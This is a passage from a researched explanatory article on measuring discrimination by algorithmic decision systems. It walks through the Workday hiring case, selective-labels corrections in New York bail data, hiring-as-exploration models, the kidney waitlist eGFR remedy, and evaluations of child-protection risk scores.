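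Workday denies wrongdoing and says its technology looks only at job qualifications, not at traits such as race or age. Ignoring those traits would not rule out adverse impact. The pymetrics games did not ask about race either, and pymetrics tried to remove bias from every model.

On 10 November 2026, Workday asked the judge to break up the age collective and to refuse the plaintiffs' request for wider class actions. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) summarises the filings. Workday argues that for most of the 15,000 there is no evidence that its AI features scored them. It also says the plaintiffs' expert did not analyse age, because the records the plaintiffs obtained contain no age data. So more than three years into the case, the plaintiffs apparently cannot calculate an impact ratio for their age claim. The judge will hear both motions on 9 March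 2027.

Workday points out that the plaintiffs describe the same outcomes, rejection or silence, from 112 employers that had switched on a disputed feature and from nearly 500 that had not. This argument is weaker than it looks, because people who join a lawsuit over rejections will mostly describe rejections, whichever employer they applied to. A useful comparison would cover all applicants, including successful ones, and test whether older people fared worse relative to younger ones at the 112 employers than at the others.

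### What a selection-rate gap proves

A significant gap in selection rates shows that a system rejected one group more often, but not why. In the United States, such a gap can be enough to start an investigation, though Bommasani and colleagues note that a 2025 executive order has put the future of this legal approach in doubt.

Suppose a job requires a licence, and a tool advances 30% of men and 21% of women. If those are also the percentages who hold the licence, the tool may have advanced everyone who has it, and the gap comes from the applicant pool. If 30% of both groups hold it, the tool has rejected three in ten of the qualified women. The selection rates are the same in both cases. Equal rates can also mislead. If 40% of the women and 30% of the men hold the licence and the tool advances 30% of each group, it rejects a quarter of the qualified women even though the impact ratio is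 1.00.

The Barcelona records contain no qualifications, so Galdón-Clavell could not separate the effects of the applicant pool, the database and the staff who used it. At pymetrics, the models' target is a plausible cause of differences in selection rates. The models learn to distinguish at least 50 of an employer's current staff from random people in the vendor's database, so they favor applicants who resemble those staff. That could leave out applicants who would do the job well in a different way. Bommasani and colleagues could not test this because they had no independent measure of how good the applicants were.

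Comparing applicants with the same qualifications would help where the records list qualifications, but only if those qualifications matter for the job. Checking that requires job performance data, which employers have only for the people they hired.

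## Correct for outcomes seen only for people who were selected

Nobody observes how well rejected job applicants would have done the job, or whether a jailed defendant would have returned to court if released. This is the problem of selective labels, in which records contain outcomes only for people whom an earlier decision selected. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) notes that banks have the same problem, because they never learn whether the applicants they turned down would have repaid their loans.

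The missing outcomes can badly distort a comparison between groups. Suppose half of the qualified White applicants for a job went to an elite university, but only a fifth of the qualified Black applicants did. A new algorithm recommends all applicants who went to an elite university, and only those, so it recommends 50% of qualified White applicants and 20% of qualified Black applicants. Now suppose that past managers hired White applicants from any university but Black applicants only from elite ones. An auditor who can check only the people hired would find that the algorithm recommends 50% of the White workers who did well and 100% of the Black ones. That is a gap of 50 points in favour of Black applicants, when the true gap is 30 points against them.

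Medical researchers call their version of the problem verification bias, because a diagnosis is certain only for patients a doctor chose to test. *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026) explains that this choice depends on the doctor's judgement and available resources as well as on the patient. If 20% of people in each of two groups have a disease, and doctors test 80% of the sick people in one group and 40% in the other, the recorded rates will be 16% and 8%. A model that treats untested patients as healthy will learn that the second group is half as likely to be ill.

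### Why success rates among selected people can mislead

The economist Gary Becker proposed an outcome test that works around the missing outcomes by comparing only the people who were selected. If Black borrowers repay their loans more often than White borrowers, the lender may be accepting only exceptionally safe Black applicants. The test is flawed because it compares averages across all borrowers, while a double standard affects marginal applicants, who only just get a loan.

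Simoiu, Corbett-Davies and Goel (2016) give an example from police searches in *The Problem of Infra-marginality in Outcome Tests for Discrimination*. Some White drivers have a 75% chance of carrying contraband, some Black drivers have a 50% chance, and the rest of both groups have a 1% chance. Officers search everyone whose chance is at least 10%, whatever their race. They find contraband in 75% of searches of White drivers and 50% of searches of Black drivers, so the outcome test wrongly suggests that they search Black drivers on weaker evidence.

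Outcomes among selected people can also hide a difference between groups. A lender could make repayment rates equal by accepting similar people from each group, but *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (2026) warns that these equal rates don't show whether the groups are equally qualified overall.

Gaebler and Goel (2024), in *A Simple, Statistically Robust Test of Discrimination*, combine the outcome test with a comparison of selection rates. They prove that if a group gets loans less often than another and its borrowers repay more often, the lender holds that group to a higher standard. The proof requires that the group's share of applicants either always rises or always falls as the chance of repayment goes up. This tends to be true when lenders can tell good risks from bad about equally well in both groups. It was approximately true in data on lending, law schools, bail and policing,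 although the lending data lacked outcomes for rejected applicants. Gaebler and Goel applied the combined test to 2.8 million stops by 56 California police agencies and found widespread discrimination in searches of Black and Hispanic people.

If the condition fails, both tests can be wrong at the same time. In another example from Simoiu and colleagues, officers search 71% of one group and find contraband in 39% of those searches. They search 64% of a second group and find contraband in 44% of those searches. By both tests, officers seem harsher on the first group, but they search members of the second group at a lower level of suspicion (25%, against 30% for the first).

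Even when the outcome test is right, it gives only the direction of the bias. Working out how many people lose a loan or their freedom requires an estimate of what the unselected people would have done.

### How lenient judges reveal the missing outcomes

Arnold, Dobbie and Hull (2021) estimated this for bail decisions in *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Algorithms*. They trained an algorithm on released defendants in New York City to predict pretrial misconduct, meaning a missed court date or a new arrest before the case ends. The algorithm uses the current charge and criminal history, but not race, and recommends releasing everyone whose predicted risk is below a chosen level. Their method has four steps.

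1. Define the gap as the difference in recommended release rates between White and Black defendants who would behave the same way if released.
2. Write the gap in terms of numbers that the records contain and four that they don't.
3. Estimate the four missing numbers among the people each judge released.
4. Extrapolate from these estimates to a judge who releases everyone.

Let F_r be the share of defendants of race r whom the algorithm recommends releasing among those who would commit misconduct, and let G_r be the same share among those who would not. If μ is the share of all defendants who would commit misconduct, then

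gap = (G_W − G_B)(1 − μ) + (F_W − F_B)μ.

The gap is therefore an average of two differences in error rates, weighted by how common each kind of defendant is.

The records show t_r, the share of each race whom the algorithm recommends releasing. They do not show μ_r, the share of each race who would commit misconduct, or ρ_r, the share who would commit misconduct and whom the algorithm would also release. With two races, that makes four unknown numbers. Once they are known, the rest is division:

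F_r = ρ_r / μ_r and G_r = (t_r − ρ_r) / (1 − μ_r).

A judge who released everyone would reveal all four, because every defendant's behaviour would be on record. No such judge exists, but New York assigns defendants to judges more or less by chance, and some judges are much more lenient than others. Suppose one judge releases 70% of defendants, and 26% of those released commit misconduct. Another releases 90%, and 32% of those released commit misconduct. A straight line through these two points reaches 35% at a release rate of 100%, so the estimate of μ is 35%. Arnold and colleagues fitted curves like this to the results of all the judges, separately for each race, and did the same for ρ.

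### What the method found in New York

The data covered 595,186 cases and 268 judges between November 2008 and November 2013. The extrapolation gave μ = 0.346 and ρ = 0.226 for White defendants, and μ = 0.436 and ρ = 0.213 for Black defendants. Among defendants who would commit misconduct, the algorithm therefore recommends releasing 0.226/0.346 = 65% of White defendants and 0.213/0.436 = 49% of Black defendants.

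When the algorithm released 73% of defendants, the same share as the city's judges, the raw gap in its recommendations was 10.4 percentage points. Among defendants with the same potential for misconduct, the gap was 7.9 points, or 76% of the raw gap.

The gap between White and Black defendants in recommended release rates is much larger among those who would commit misconduct (16.5 points) than among those who would not (about 2.5 points). For the second group, the published figures imply that the algorithm recommends releasing about 85% of White defendants and 83% of Black defendants. About 39% of all defendants would commit misconduct, so the overall gap is roughly 0.39 × 16.5 + 0.61 × 2.5 = 7.9 points. Defendants who would commit misconduct account for 6.4 of those points, and only that part is statistically distinguishable from zero.

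The size of the gap therefore depends on what counts as a cost. If the only cost is jailing people who would have stayed out of trouble, the gap is 2.5 points, or about 25 more people jailed per 1,000 such Black defendants, and it could be due to chance. The gap is 7.9 points if any difference in treatment between people who would behave the same way counts as a cost. We find this broader measure more convincing here, because "misconduct" includes a single missed court date and an arrest that may never lead to a conviction.

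The judges' decisions had a smaller gap than the algorithm's. Using the same definition, Arnold, Dobbie and Hull (2022), in *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Bail Decisions*, put the judges' gap at 4.2 points by their most conservative estimate. Closing it would have meant releasing about 2,609 more Black defendants a year. On the same scale, the algorithm's gap comes to nearly 5,000 people a year. Replacing the judges with this algorithm at the same release rate would probably have widened the gap.

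### How much the correction changed

Arnold and colleagues also calculated the gap without the correction, using only defendants whom judges had released. The result was only 1.2 points lower than the corrected gap, a difference of borderline statistical significance. An auditor without access to judge assignments would have reached much the same conclusion.

The correction was small partly because New York releases most defendants, so most outcomes are on record. It will usually matter more where decision-makers select few people. Based on the overall records alone, the share of White defendants in New York with the potential for misconduct could be anywhere from 20.4% to 43.7%. The low figure assumes that none of the detained White defendants would have committed misconduct if released, and the high figure assumes that all of them would have. The range is 23.3 points wide because judges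 detained 23.3% of White defendants. An employer that interviews 5% of applicants would face a range 95 points wide.

The correction also matters more when decision-makers apply different standards to each group or act on information missing from the records. In the university example above, managers had hired Black applicants only if they had the one qualification that the algorithm rewards, so the people with known outcomes were very different from the rest of their group. A high selection rate limits the error this can cause, but an auditor can't assume that a naive estimate will be as accurate elsewhere as it was in New York.

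### What the method requires

The first requirement is that defendants are assigned to judges by chance. New York rotates judges through court shifts, and defendants usually appear shortly after arrest, so lawyers and police can rarely choose the judge. Arnold and colleagues compared judges working in the same court at the same time, and found that defendants' characteristics did not significantly predict whether they got a lenient judge (p = 0.300 for White defendants and 0.101 for Black defendants). The judge must also affect misconduct only through the release decision. This seems reasonable for bail judges, who make a single decision and then hand the case on.

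The judges must also differ in leniency, and some must release nearly everyone. Otherwise the curve must be extended far beyond the data, much as in a cut-off design that lacks cases near the threshold. The curve's shape affects the estimates even in New York. A straight line gave an estimate of 40.0% for the misconduct potential of Black defendants, while the more flexible curve used for the main results gave 43.6%. The estimated gap in the judges' own decisions was 5.4 points with the line and 4.2 with the curve.

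Anyone who distrusts such curves can use a range instead. The gap in judges' decisions must be between 2 and 9 points based on judges who release 80% of defendants, and between 4 and 7 based on judges who release 90%. Neither range includes zero, so the finding of a gap doesn't depend on the choice of curve. The researchers also tested the extrapolation on predicted misconduct, which they could calculate for everyone, including people in jail. The curves came close to the true averages, although the one for White defendants narrowly missed.

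Many organisations don't assign cases by chance, which leaves them with weaker options. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) derives ranges for cases where the decision-maker has information that isn't in the records. Getting a single figure rather than a range requires assuming that selected and unselected people with the same records would have had the same outcomes on average. *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (2026) instead uses clinicians' guesses about how patients would have recovered when treatment decisions made this impossible to observe. Such guesses are better than leaving those patients out, but they could carry the same biases as the original decisions.

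The hardest requirement to meet is that the recorded outcome be unbiased. Re-arrest depends on what police do as well as what defendants do. If police patrol Black neighbourhoods more heavily, some Black defendants will be recorded for misconduct when White defendants who did the same thing will not. The method would then compare Black defendants with White defendants who had behaved worse, and would probably make the gap look too small. Arnold and colleagues acknowledge that their measure takes such differences as given, so a gap of zero would not show that the wider system was fair.

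Missed court dates are less affected by policing, and they are the only risk that New York law required judges to consider. This measure is imperfect too, because a defendant may miss court for lack of transport or time off work.

### Building an algorithm without the gap

In later work, *Building Non-Discriminatory Algorithms in Selected Data*, Arnold, Dobbie and Hull (2024) used the same corrections to remove the gap. They studied a simple model that adds up 12 facts about a defendant's record and charges, each multiplied by a weight. The gap in scores between Black and White defendants with the same misconduct potential is then

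Δ = Σ Γ_k β_k,

where β_k is the weight on fact k and Γ_k is how much that fact differs between the two groups at equal misconduct potential. Suppose Black defendants are 10 percentage points more likely to have an earlier felony conviction than White defendants who would behave the same way, and the model adds 12 points of risk for such a conviction. That fact alone raises the average score of Black defendants by 0.10 × 12 = 1.2 points.

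All 12 inputs differed between Black and White defendants with the same misconduct potential, and nearly all of the differences raised Black defendants' scores. Overall, the conventional model scored Black defendants 2.5 points (8%) higher than White defendants with the same potential. Subtracting each difference Γ_k from Black defendants' inputs before training removed this gap and cut the mean squared error of the predictions by 12.1%.

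Arnold and colleagues call this a rare "free lunch", but the gain in accuracy came from correcting for the missing outcomes, which reduced the error by about 12.5% on its own and barely changed the gap. Removing the gap then reduced accuracy, but only by a small part of that gain.

The approach should be feasible elsewhere, since versions trained only on released defendants also left small, statistically insignificant gaps. Either model may break US law, the conventional one by scoring similar people differently and the repaired one by explicitly using race to adjust the inputs.

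### Learning about applicants whom an employer rarely hires

Employers see outcomes for a much smaller share of people than bail courts do, because they reject most applicants. Training a model on past hires also doesn't reward it for gathering more data. If the model gives a group low scores, the employer interviews few of its members and collects little evidence that could correct the scores. Retraining can even make the problem worse. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026) gives a small theoretical example in which a model is trained only on the people it accepts. The training data contains only successes, and retraining pushes the model to the most extreme setting available.

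In *Hiring as Exploration*, Li, Raymond and Bergman (2025) compared a model that gives weight to learning with a second model. They used 88,666 applications for consulting, finance and data jobs at a large US company, whose recruiters reject 95% of applicants based on their résumés. Both models started with the outcomes of people interviewed in 2016 and 2017. Each then chose whom to interview from the applicants of 2018 and early 2019, selecting as many people as the recruiters had.

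The conventional model ranked applicants by their predicted chance of being hired if interviewed. The exploring model added a bonus for uncertainty:

score = predicted chance + 1.96 × uncertainty.

The uncertainty is larger for applicants whose backgrounds are rare in the training data. If one applicant has a predicted chance of 12% with an uncertainty of 2 points, and another has 10% with an uncertainty of 5, the conventional model ranks the first higher. The exploring model adds a bonus for uncertainty, which gives them scores of 15.9 and 19.8, and selects the second for an interview. The result is then added to the model's data, so the bonus for similar applicants shrinks over time.

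| | Black or Hispanic | Asian | White | Estimated share hired after interview |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All applicants | 13.3% | 58.2% | 28.5% | – |
| Chosen by recruiters | 9.4% | 56.8% | 33.8% | 10% |
| Chosen by conventional model | 4.2% | 55.5% | 40.2% | 32% |
| Chosen by exploring model | 24.3% | 42.6% | 33.0% | 27% |

Per 1,000 interviews, Black and Hispanic applicants would get 52 fewer under the conventional model than under the recruiters, and 149 more under the exploring model. Nearly all of those extra interviews would come from Asian applicants, who made up most of the pool, so their applications were less unusual. When Li and colleagues hid race, ethnicity and gender from the exploring model, Black and Hispanic applicants' share of interviews fell to 14%, close to their share of applicants. The Asian share rose to 63% and the White share fell to 23%. Which group lost interviews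 therefore depended on the model's inputs, even though the model had no diversity goal.

The hiring rates in the last column are less certain than the shares, because the company never interviewed most of the people the models chose. Li and colleagues estimated those people's outcomes by giving more weight to similar applicants who were interviewed. If recruiters interviewed one in 20 people with a certain profile and a model would have chosen all of them, the one interviewed person counts 20 times. This works only if recruiters didn't pick the best of the 20 using something missing from the data. It's plausible that they didn't, since they never met the applicants and saw mostly the same standardised information as the models.

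The company also assigned applicants to recruiters at random, which made it possible to test whether recruiters could spot hidden talent. If they could, the strictest recruiters should have chosen the strongest applicants, but their choices did no better in interviews than those of lenient recruiters. Li and colleagues then looked at applicants who got an interview only because they drew a lenient recruiter. The company hired about 8.5% of those with high scores from the exploring model and 6.3% of those with low scores. That difference is far smaller than the one between 27% and 10%, and it could be due to chance.

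Better evidence comes from people the company did interview. Li and colleagues had the exploring model and a model of the recruiters' preferences each pick half of these interviewees. The company hired 16.6% of the people only the exploring model picked and 6.3% of those only the recruiter model picked. The models therefore probably choose better than the recruiters, but we wouldn't rely on the estimate that they nearly triple the hiring rate.

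Exploration lowers the hiring rate at first. By these estimates, the exploring model would produce about 50 fewer hires per 1,000 interviews than the conventional one, although the two were level by the end of the period. The researchers saw no sign that either model learned much in those 16 months, partly because each could learn only from people whom recruiters had also interviewed. In a simulation where Black applicants became steadily stronger, the exploring model detected the change much sooner. In simulations where a minority group became weaker, it selected far fewer of that group's members, so the bonus doesn't guarantee any group a lasting share of interviews.

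Managers decide who is hired, so being hired has the same weakness as re-arrest as an outcome measure. If interviewers undervalue Black candidates, the exploring model will select more of them for interviews, record their rejections and lower its estimates of their chances of being hired. Job performance would be a better outcome to train on, but the company had ratings for only 296 of the nearly 49,000 applicants in the training data.

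## Use policy changes, cut-offs and trials to measure effects on people

The measures so far show who gets chosen and who should have been, but not whether anyone ended up sicker, poorer or less safe because an organisation used an algorithm. To find that out, an evaluator has to compare what happened to people with what would have happened to them without the algorithm. Nobody can observe the latter, so the evaluator has to estimate it from other people or from the same population at an earlier time.

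In a trial, researchers create the stand-ins by assigning people at random. Otherwise, they rely on a natural experiment, which is a rule change, cut-off or chance assignment that they did not arrange but can use to estimate an effect. There are four main designs.

| Design | What it compares | What has to be true | Sign that it isn't |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interrupted time series | One group before and after a change | The old trend would have continued | Outcomes shift before the change, or shift as much for people it didn't affect |
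| Difference-in-differences | The change in one group with the change in another | Both groups would otherwise have changed by the same amount | The gap between the groups was already growing or shrinking |
| Regression discontinuity | People just above and just below a cut-off | They differ only in which side they fall on | People bunch on one side, or their age or earlier illnesses jump at the cut-off |
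| Randomised access | Cases decided with and without the algorithm, split by chance | Only chance decides, and one group's treatment doesn't affect the other | The groups differed beforehand, or the untreated group did worse when more cases had the algorithm |

### A corrected formula on the kidney waiting list

In the United States, kidneys from deceased donors are allocated largely by how long patients have waited. An adult's waiting time starts with dialysis, or earlier if the patient is on the list and has an estimated kidney function (eGFR) of 20 or less. Doctors estimate kidney function from creatinine, a waste product in the blood. Some formulas raised the result for Black patients. *Early Trends in US Waitlist Outcomes under OPTN Waiting Time Modifications* (Lyden, Miller and colleagues, 2024) explains that this made them appear healthier than other patients of the same age, sex and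 creatinine level. HCPLive's *OPTN Policy Gave Back Time, Increased Transplants for Black Kidney Candidates* puts the increase at about 16% to 18%.

With a 16% increase, a Black patient's function had to fall to 17.2 before the formula gave 20. A patient losing 2 points a year would have qualified about 1.4 years late.

The fault here was in an input. Waiting time remained the measure used to rank patients, but a wrong reading made it start too late. Hospitals could therefore recalculate old test results without the race term and move each patient's start date earlier. The hospital that ranked patients by predicted cost could not correct its ranking this way, because it first had to choose something else to predict.

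The Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network (OPTN), which runs the national waiting list, banned race-based formulas on 27 July 2022. A second policy required hospitals to restore the waiting time that Black candidates had lost. According to OPTN's *Waiting time modifications for candidates affected by race-inclusive eGFR calculations*, it took effect on 5 January 2023, and hospitals had until 3 January 2024 to finish. A Mass General Brigham press release, *National Policy to Remedy Harms of Race-Based Kidney Function Estimation*, instead dates the second policy to December 2023. An analyst who used that date would count nearly a year of corrections in the "before" period.

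Rohan Khazanchi and colleagues estimated the effect of the second policy in *JAMA Internal Medicine* in March 2026, using an interrupted time series. In its usual form, this design fits a line with a break in it. If Y_t is the transplant rate in month t, t₀ is the month the policy starts, and P_t is 0 before that month and 1 from then on, then

Y_t = α + βt + γP_t + δ(t − t₀)P_t + error.

The first two terms describe the old trend, γ is the jump when the policy starts, and δ is the change in slope afterwards.

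HealthDay (2026) reports the results for 181,314 candidates, 31.1% of them Black. Hospitals had corrected the waiting times of 21,119 people by June 2025. The median gain was 1.7 years and the mean was 2.4 years (51,061 years in total), so some people had lost far more than the median. Transplants among Black candidates jumped by 5.3 per 1,000 listings, then fell by 0.10 per 1,000 a month. Among all other candidates, there was no significant jump (0.6 per 1,000), and the rate fell at the same pace.

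The later decline was equally fast for people the policy didn't cover, so it doesn't mean the benefit wore off. Pranav Garimella, chief medical officer of the American Kidney Fund, told HCPLive that rates flattened because the policy had made up for past unfairness. The 5.3 figure averages over all Black candidates, but only about 37% of them received a correction. If the policy made no difference to the rest, the effect was roughly 14 transplants per 1,000 corrected listings.

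Some of the jump may have other causes. The data begin in January 2022 (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026), which leaves 12 months to establish the old trend. The ban on race-based formulas came in the seventh of those months, so the last five already reflect a different rule. Hospitals also made the corrections gradually over a year, which should produce a slope more than a sudden jump. By July 2023 they had completed 6,103 corrections, and only 12 of 232 kidney programmes had confirmed that they had finished (Howell, 2023, *6 Month Waiting Time Modification/ 1 Year Race-Neutral eGFR Calculations Monitoring Report*).

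Another result suggests that the policy itself had an effect. Waiting time affects who gets a deceased donor's kidney but not who gets one from a living relative or friend. HCPLive reports that deceased-donor transplants rose among Black candidates both before and after they started dialysis, while living-donor transplants did not change significantly. A general improvement in Black patients' access to surgery would probably have raised both kinds of transplant.

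Garimella says the correction did not harm other patients, because their transplants didn't fall. But each kidney can go to only one person, so if the supply had been fixed, an extra 5.3 transplants per 1,000 Black candidates would have meant about 2.4 fewer per 1,000 among everyone else, who outnumber them by more than two to one. The supply was growing, which could have hidden such a loss. Even so, the correction took away no time that other patients were entitled to keep, since they had moved ahead only because of the faulty formula.

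Many Black patients got no waiting time back. Jesse Schold, a transplant researcher at the University of Colorado, found that hospitals corrected 32% of Black candidates' listings in the first year, with large differences between centres. He suggests in Glasgow (2026), *A Race-Inclusive Policy Kept Many Black Patients Off the Kidney Transplant Waiting*, that people with better access to care were more likely to have the old test results that hospitals needed. *A Single-Center Assessment of the Race Neutral eGFR Calculation* reports that, of 274 eligible patients at one hospital, 109 received a correction, 104 lacked the laboratory records and nine had died. A correction that depends on old records can miss the people with the fewest records, who may have lost the most time.

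### Subtracting the change in another group

Difference-in-differences deals with changes that affect everyone, such as a growing supply of kidneys, by subtracting the change in a comparison group:

effect = (A after − A before) − (B after − B before).

The result depends heavily on which group is used as group B. *2 Year Race-Neutral eGFR Calculations Monitoring Report* (Li, 2024) compares people who joined the list in the year before the July 2022 ban with those who joined in the year after. The chance of a deceased-donor transplant within a year of joining rose from 23.7% to 26.9% for Black candidates, or 3.2 percentage points. It rose by 1.2 points for White candidates and 3.3 for Asian candidates. The estimated effect is 2 points if group B is White candidates and about zero if it is Asian candidates, although neither policy changed the formula for either group.

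Deaths on the waiting list are also hard to interpret. They fell from 5.14 to 4.27 per 100 patient-years among Black candidates, but they fell in every other group too, and by more among Hispanic candidates. Li warns that the policy may not explain the fall. The monthly series is better evidence for the kidney correction because it can at least show when the change happened.

Evaluators can check the assumption of equal changes by looking at earlier years. If the gap between the groups was stable for a long time and changed only when the policy began, the design is more believable. *Algorithms, Humans, and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems* (Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan, 2026) applies this check to a risk score in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania.

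Since August 2016, staff in Allegheny County have used the Allegheny Family Screening Tool when someone reports a child at risk. The tool gives a score from 1 to 20 for the risk that a court will remove the child from home within two years. Call screeners then decide whether to send an investigator. If the score is above 17 and the family has a child of 16 or under, they send one by default and need a supervisor's approval not to.

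The researchers used 79,725 reports, mostly of neglect, from 2010 to September 2019. They compared reports involving at least one Black child with reports involving White children but no Black children. Both groups were subject to the tool, so the design measures how the tool changed the gap between them.

| Outcome | Black–White gap before, in points | Change in the gap |
|---|---|---|
| Investigated | 10.9 | −3.3 |
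| Investigated, with similar reports and equal scores | 6.4 | −3.1 |
| Investigated, highest scores only | 9.2 | −6.0 |
| Child removed within three months | 3.5 | −1.7 |

In the raw figures, investigations fell by about 4 points for reports involving Black children and by less than 1 point for other reports. The yearly results show that the gap narrowed sharply when the tool was introduced and then partly widened again, although the reduction lasted among reports with the highest scores. The quarterly results are noisy but show no steady trend before the tool was introduced.

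For removals, the researchers also used abuse reports as a comparison. Pennsylvania law requires an investigation of every abuse report, whatever the score, so the tool cannot have changed who was investigated in those cases. The researchers subtracted the change in the Black–White removal gap among abuse reports from the change among neglect reports, which removes the effect of any other county policy that changed both gaps equally. The result is the 1.7-point reduction in the table, or 17 removals per 1,000 reports. The 95% interval runs from a reduction of 3.5 points to an increase of 0.1, so the finding is weaker than the one for investigations.

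A smaller gap could still hurt children if staff stopped investigating cases that needed it. Rittenhouse and colleagues counted uninvestigated reports where a child was removed within six months. These fell from 15.0 to 11.7 per 1,000 reports for White children and from 30.2 to 27.0 for Black children. Unnecessary investigations also fell overall, although under one of the two definitions they rose among the reports with the highest scores.

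This check has the same weakness as the score. Caseworkers and courts decide which children to remove, so counting removals cannot identify children who suffered unnoticed or children the county removed without good reason. The researchers argue that the tool should not have changed how often these errors happen, because the caseworkers who investigate families never see the score.

Two of the three researchers, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan, built the tool under contract to the county and still work with it. They also declare interests in a company that sells data analytics consulting. These ties don't make the figures wrong, but an independent team should repeat the analysis and check the choice of comparison groups in particular.

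### What a cut-off reveals about each group

A default that applies to a score of 18 but not 17 suggests another comparison. Families just above and just below such a line should be very similar, while the organisation treats them differently. If R is the score, c the cut-off and Y the outcome, the effect for group g is

effect_g = lim(r↓c) E[Y | R = r, g] − lim(r↑c) E[Y | R = r, g],

which is the jump in the group's average outcome at the cut-off. This requires that average outcomes would otherwise change smoothly with the score, and that nobody can adjust a score to get a particular result. A cluster of patients just above the line would suggest that doctors had been changing their entries. Rittenhouse and colleagues say that work on the families around Allegheny's line is under way. A score with only 20 values makes this harder, and the underlying predicted probability would allow a closer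 comparison.

The jump, calculated separately for each group, shows how much people at the margin gain from a place. Becker's outcome test cannot show this because it relies on averages. The jump could also be used to estimate the care programme's benefit to each group, which is missing from the study of the US health risk score. Suppose that crossing the line for automatic identification raised enrolment from 10% to 50% in both groups, and that average hospital stays fell by 1.2 days for Black patients and 0.4 days for White patients. If the line affected health only through enrolment, dividing these falls by the 40-point rise gives a benefit of 3 days per Black patient enrolled because of the line and 1 day per White patient. Moving a place at the margin from a White patient to a Black patient would then reduce total time in hospital by 2 days.

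The result applies only to people near the cut-off. A bad target may have given some sick people scores far below it, and a cut-off design can't show what those people lost.

Hospitals also keep changing their models and thresholds. A patient with a predicted risk of 12% gets treatment when the threshold is 10%, but not after it rises to 15%. If the hospital bases its updates on earlier patients' results, one person's treatment can affect a later person's score, which makes the standard method invalid. *Designing a quasi-experiment to study the clinical impact of adaptive risk prediction* (Odeh-Couvertier, Zayas-Cabán and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to keep using the design.

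1. Work out the score each patient would have received under every version of the model and threshold so far.
2. Reduce these scores to a few numbers that capture most of the differences between versions.
3. Fit one curve for treated patients and one for untreated patients, relating their outcomes to those numbers.
4. Use both curves to predict each patient's outcome with and without treatment, then average the difference, giving most weight to patients near the current threshold.

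If the hospital has changed the model once, each patient has two relevant scores, one from each version. Patients who match on both are comparable even if they arrived months apart and only one of them got treatment. This comparison works only if outcomes change smoothly with both scores and the evaluator has enough stored data to recalculate them.

Odeh-Couvertier and colleagues tested the method on simulated heart patients, for whom they knew the true effect. With a moving threshold, they estimated that referral raised attendance at a prevention visit by 24.0 percentage points, when the true figure was 24.7. The estimate was less accurate when the model itself changed. In a scenario that removed race and gender from the model, they estimated an effect of 12.8 points when the true effect was 9.0, although the 95% interval (3.4 to 22.1) included the true value. Over 2,000 repetitions of each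 scenario, the method had less bias and smaller errors than four alternatives.

They advise hospitals to wait before the first update and to make later ones small and infrequent. The simulations used 3,000 patients and did not estimate effects by group. A group that made up 5% of those patients would have only 150 members, few of them near the threshold. A hospital would therefore need far more data to learn whether the treatment helped that group less than others.

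### A trial of a child-protection score

Randomised access avoids most of these difficulties. In *Better Together?*, Grimon and Mills (2025) ran a trial in one of Colorado's largest counties. Teams of about six social workers there meet each weekday and choose about 30% of reported families to investigate.

The county's score also runs from 1 to 20 and predicts whether the agency will remove a child from home within two years. It relies mainly on the family's past contact with child protection, and uses neither race nor the new allegation. Removal is a poor measure of maltreatment. Unnoticed abuse doesn't lead to removal, and if staff were once quicker to remove poor children, an accurate model will predict more removals for poor children.

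For 17 months, teams could see scores only for randomly selected families. A family that was reported again kept its original assignment, so the researchers could follow children over time without teams seeing scores for the untreated group. Teams recorded the score in at least 73% of the cases where they could see it, although nobody required them to use it.

Of the 4,681 children in the full sample, 3,431 were referred in the first year, and Grimon and Mills had enough follow-up on them to use hospital records, which the model's developers had never seen. Hospital visits for injuries fell 29%, from 210 to about 150 per 1,000 children (95% interval: 13 to 107 fewer visits per 1,000). The share of children in the worst 1% on an index of harm fell from 1.6% to 0.5%, or about 20 children.

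The index combines injuries with other visits that can indicate abuse or neglect, such as avoidable emergencies. Visits that doctors had coded as maltreatment were too rare to show an effect, so the claim that maltreatment fell is an inference from the other measures. The inference is reasonable because visits for cancer and COVID did not change, which suggests that families weren't simply avoiding hospitals.

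A coding error in the trial affected how the software assigned a small number of families, and scores were available for 61 children in the untreated group. The two groups were similar before the trial, though less clearly so in the hospital sample (p = 0.106) than in the full one (p = 0.438), and adjusting for the differences did not change the main results. Untreated children did no worse on days when teams had scores for more of the other families, so the gains don't seem to have come from making untreated children worse off.

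Without the score, harm was higher among Black, Hispanic and low-income children and among girls. These gaps were 50% to 80% smaller with the score. None of the four reductions is statistically significant by itself, but together they are very unlikely to be due to chance (p < 0.001). The evidence is most limited for Black children, who made up about 4% of the sample.

Access to the score also changed which Black children the teams investigated. Without it, they were 60 percentage points more likely to investigate Black children with below-average scores than other children with similar scores, but with it the rates were about the same. Some groups had only 23 children, so the true gap could be far from 60 points, but the direction of the result was the same in several checks.

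### Why the outcome can differ from the score

Injuries fell because teams made better choices among children with similar scores. The share of children they investigated stayed the same, both overall and among those with high scores. Investigators found injuries on about 11% of the children they visited when the team had seen the score, compared with 6% when it hadn't. Among children whom the teams decided not to investigate, later harm was lower when the team had seen the score.

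Meeting notes suggest how this happened. Teams that had the score more often discussed siblings, custody and whether a problem was new. Grimon and Mills think a quick summary of the family's history let teams focus more on the current allegation, which was not available to the model. The benefits were concentrated in complicated cases, which fits this explanation.

They then estimated what would have happened if the county had automatically investigated the highest-scoring 30% of children. Ranking the untreated group by score is enough to show whom this rule would select. It would have selected significantly more Hispanic and low-income children than workers chose on their own. The estimated gaps in investigations by race, ethnicity, sex and income were all wider under the automatic rule than when workers made the decisions with access to the score, although some of these estimates are imprecise.

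The effect of automatic decisions on harm is harder to estimate, because the rule would have led to different treatment for some children. Where the workers and the rule agreed, the researchers used the real outcome. Where only the workers had investigated, they assumed the child would have been no worse off without a visit, which favours the rule. Where only the rule would have investigated, they tried a range of possible benefits. Even with this advantage, the rule did no better than workers with the score unless visits were implausibly effective, and the difference was not statistically significant.

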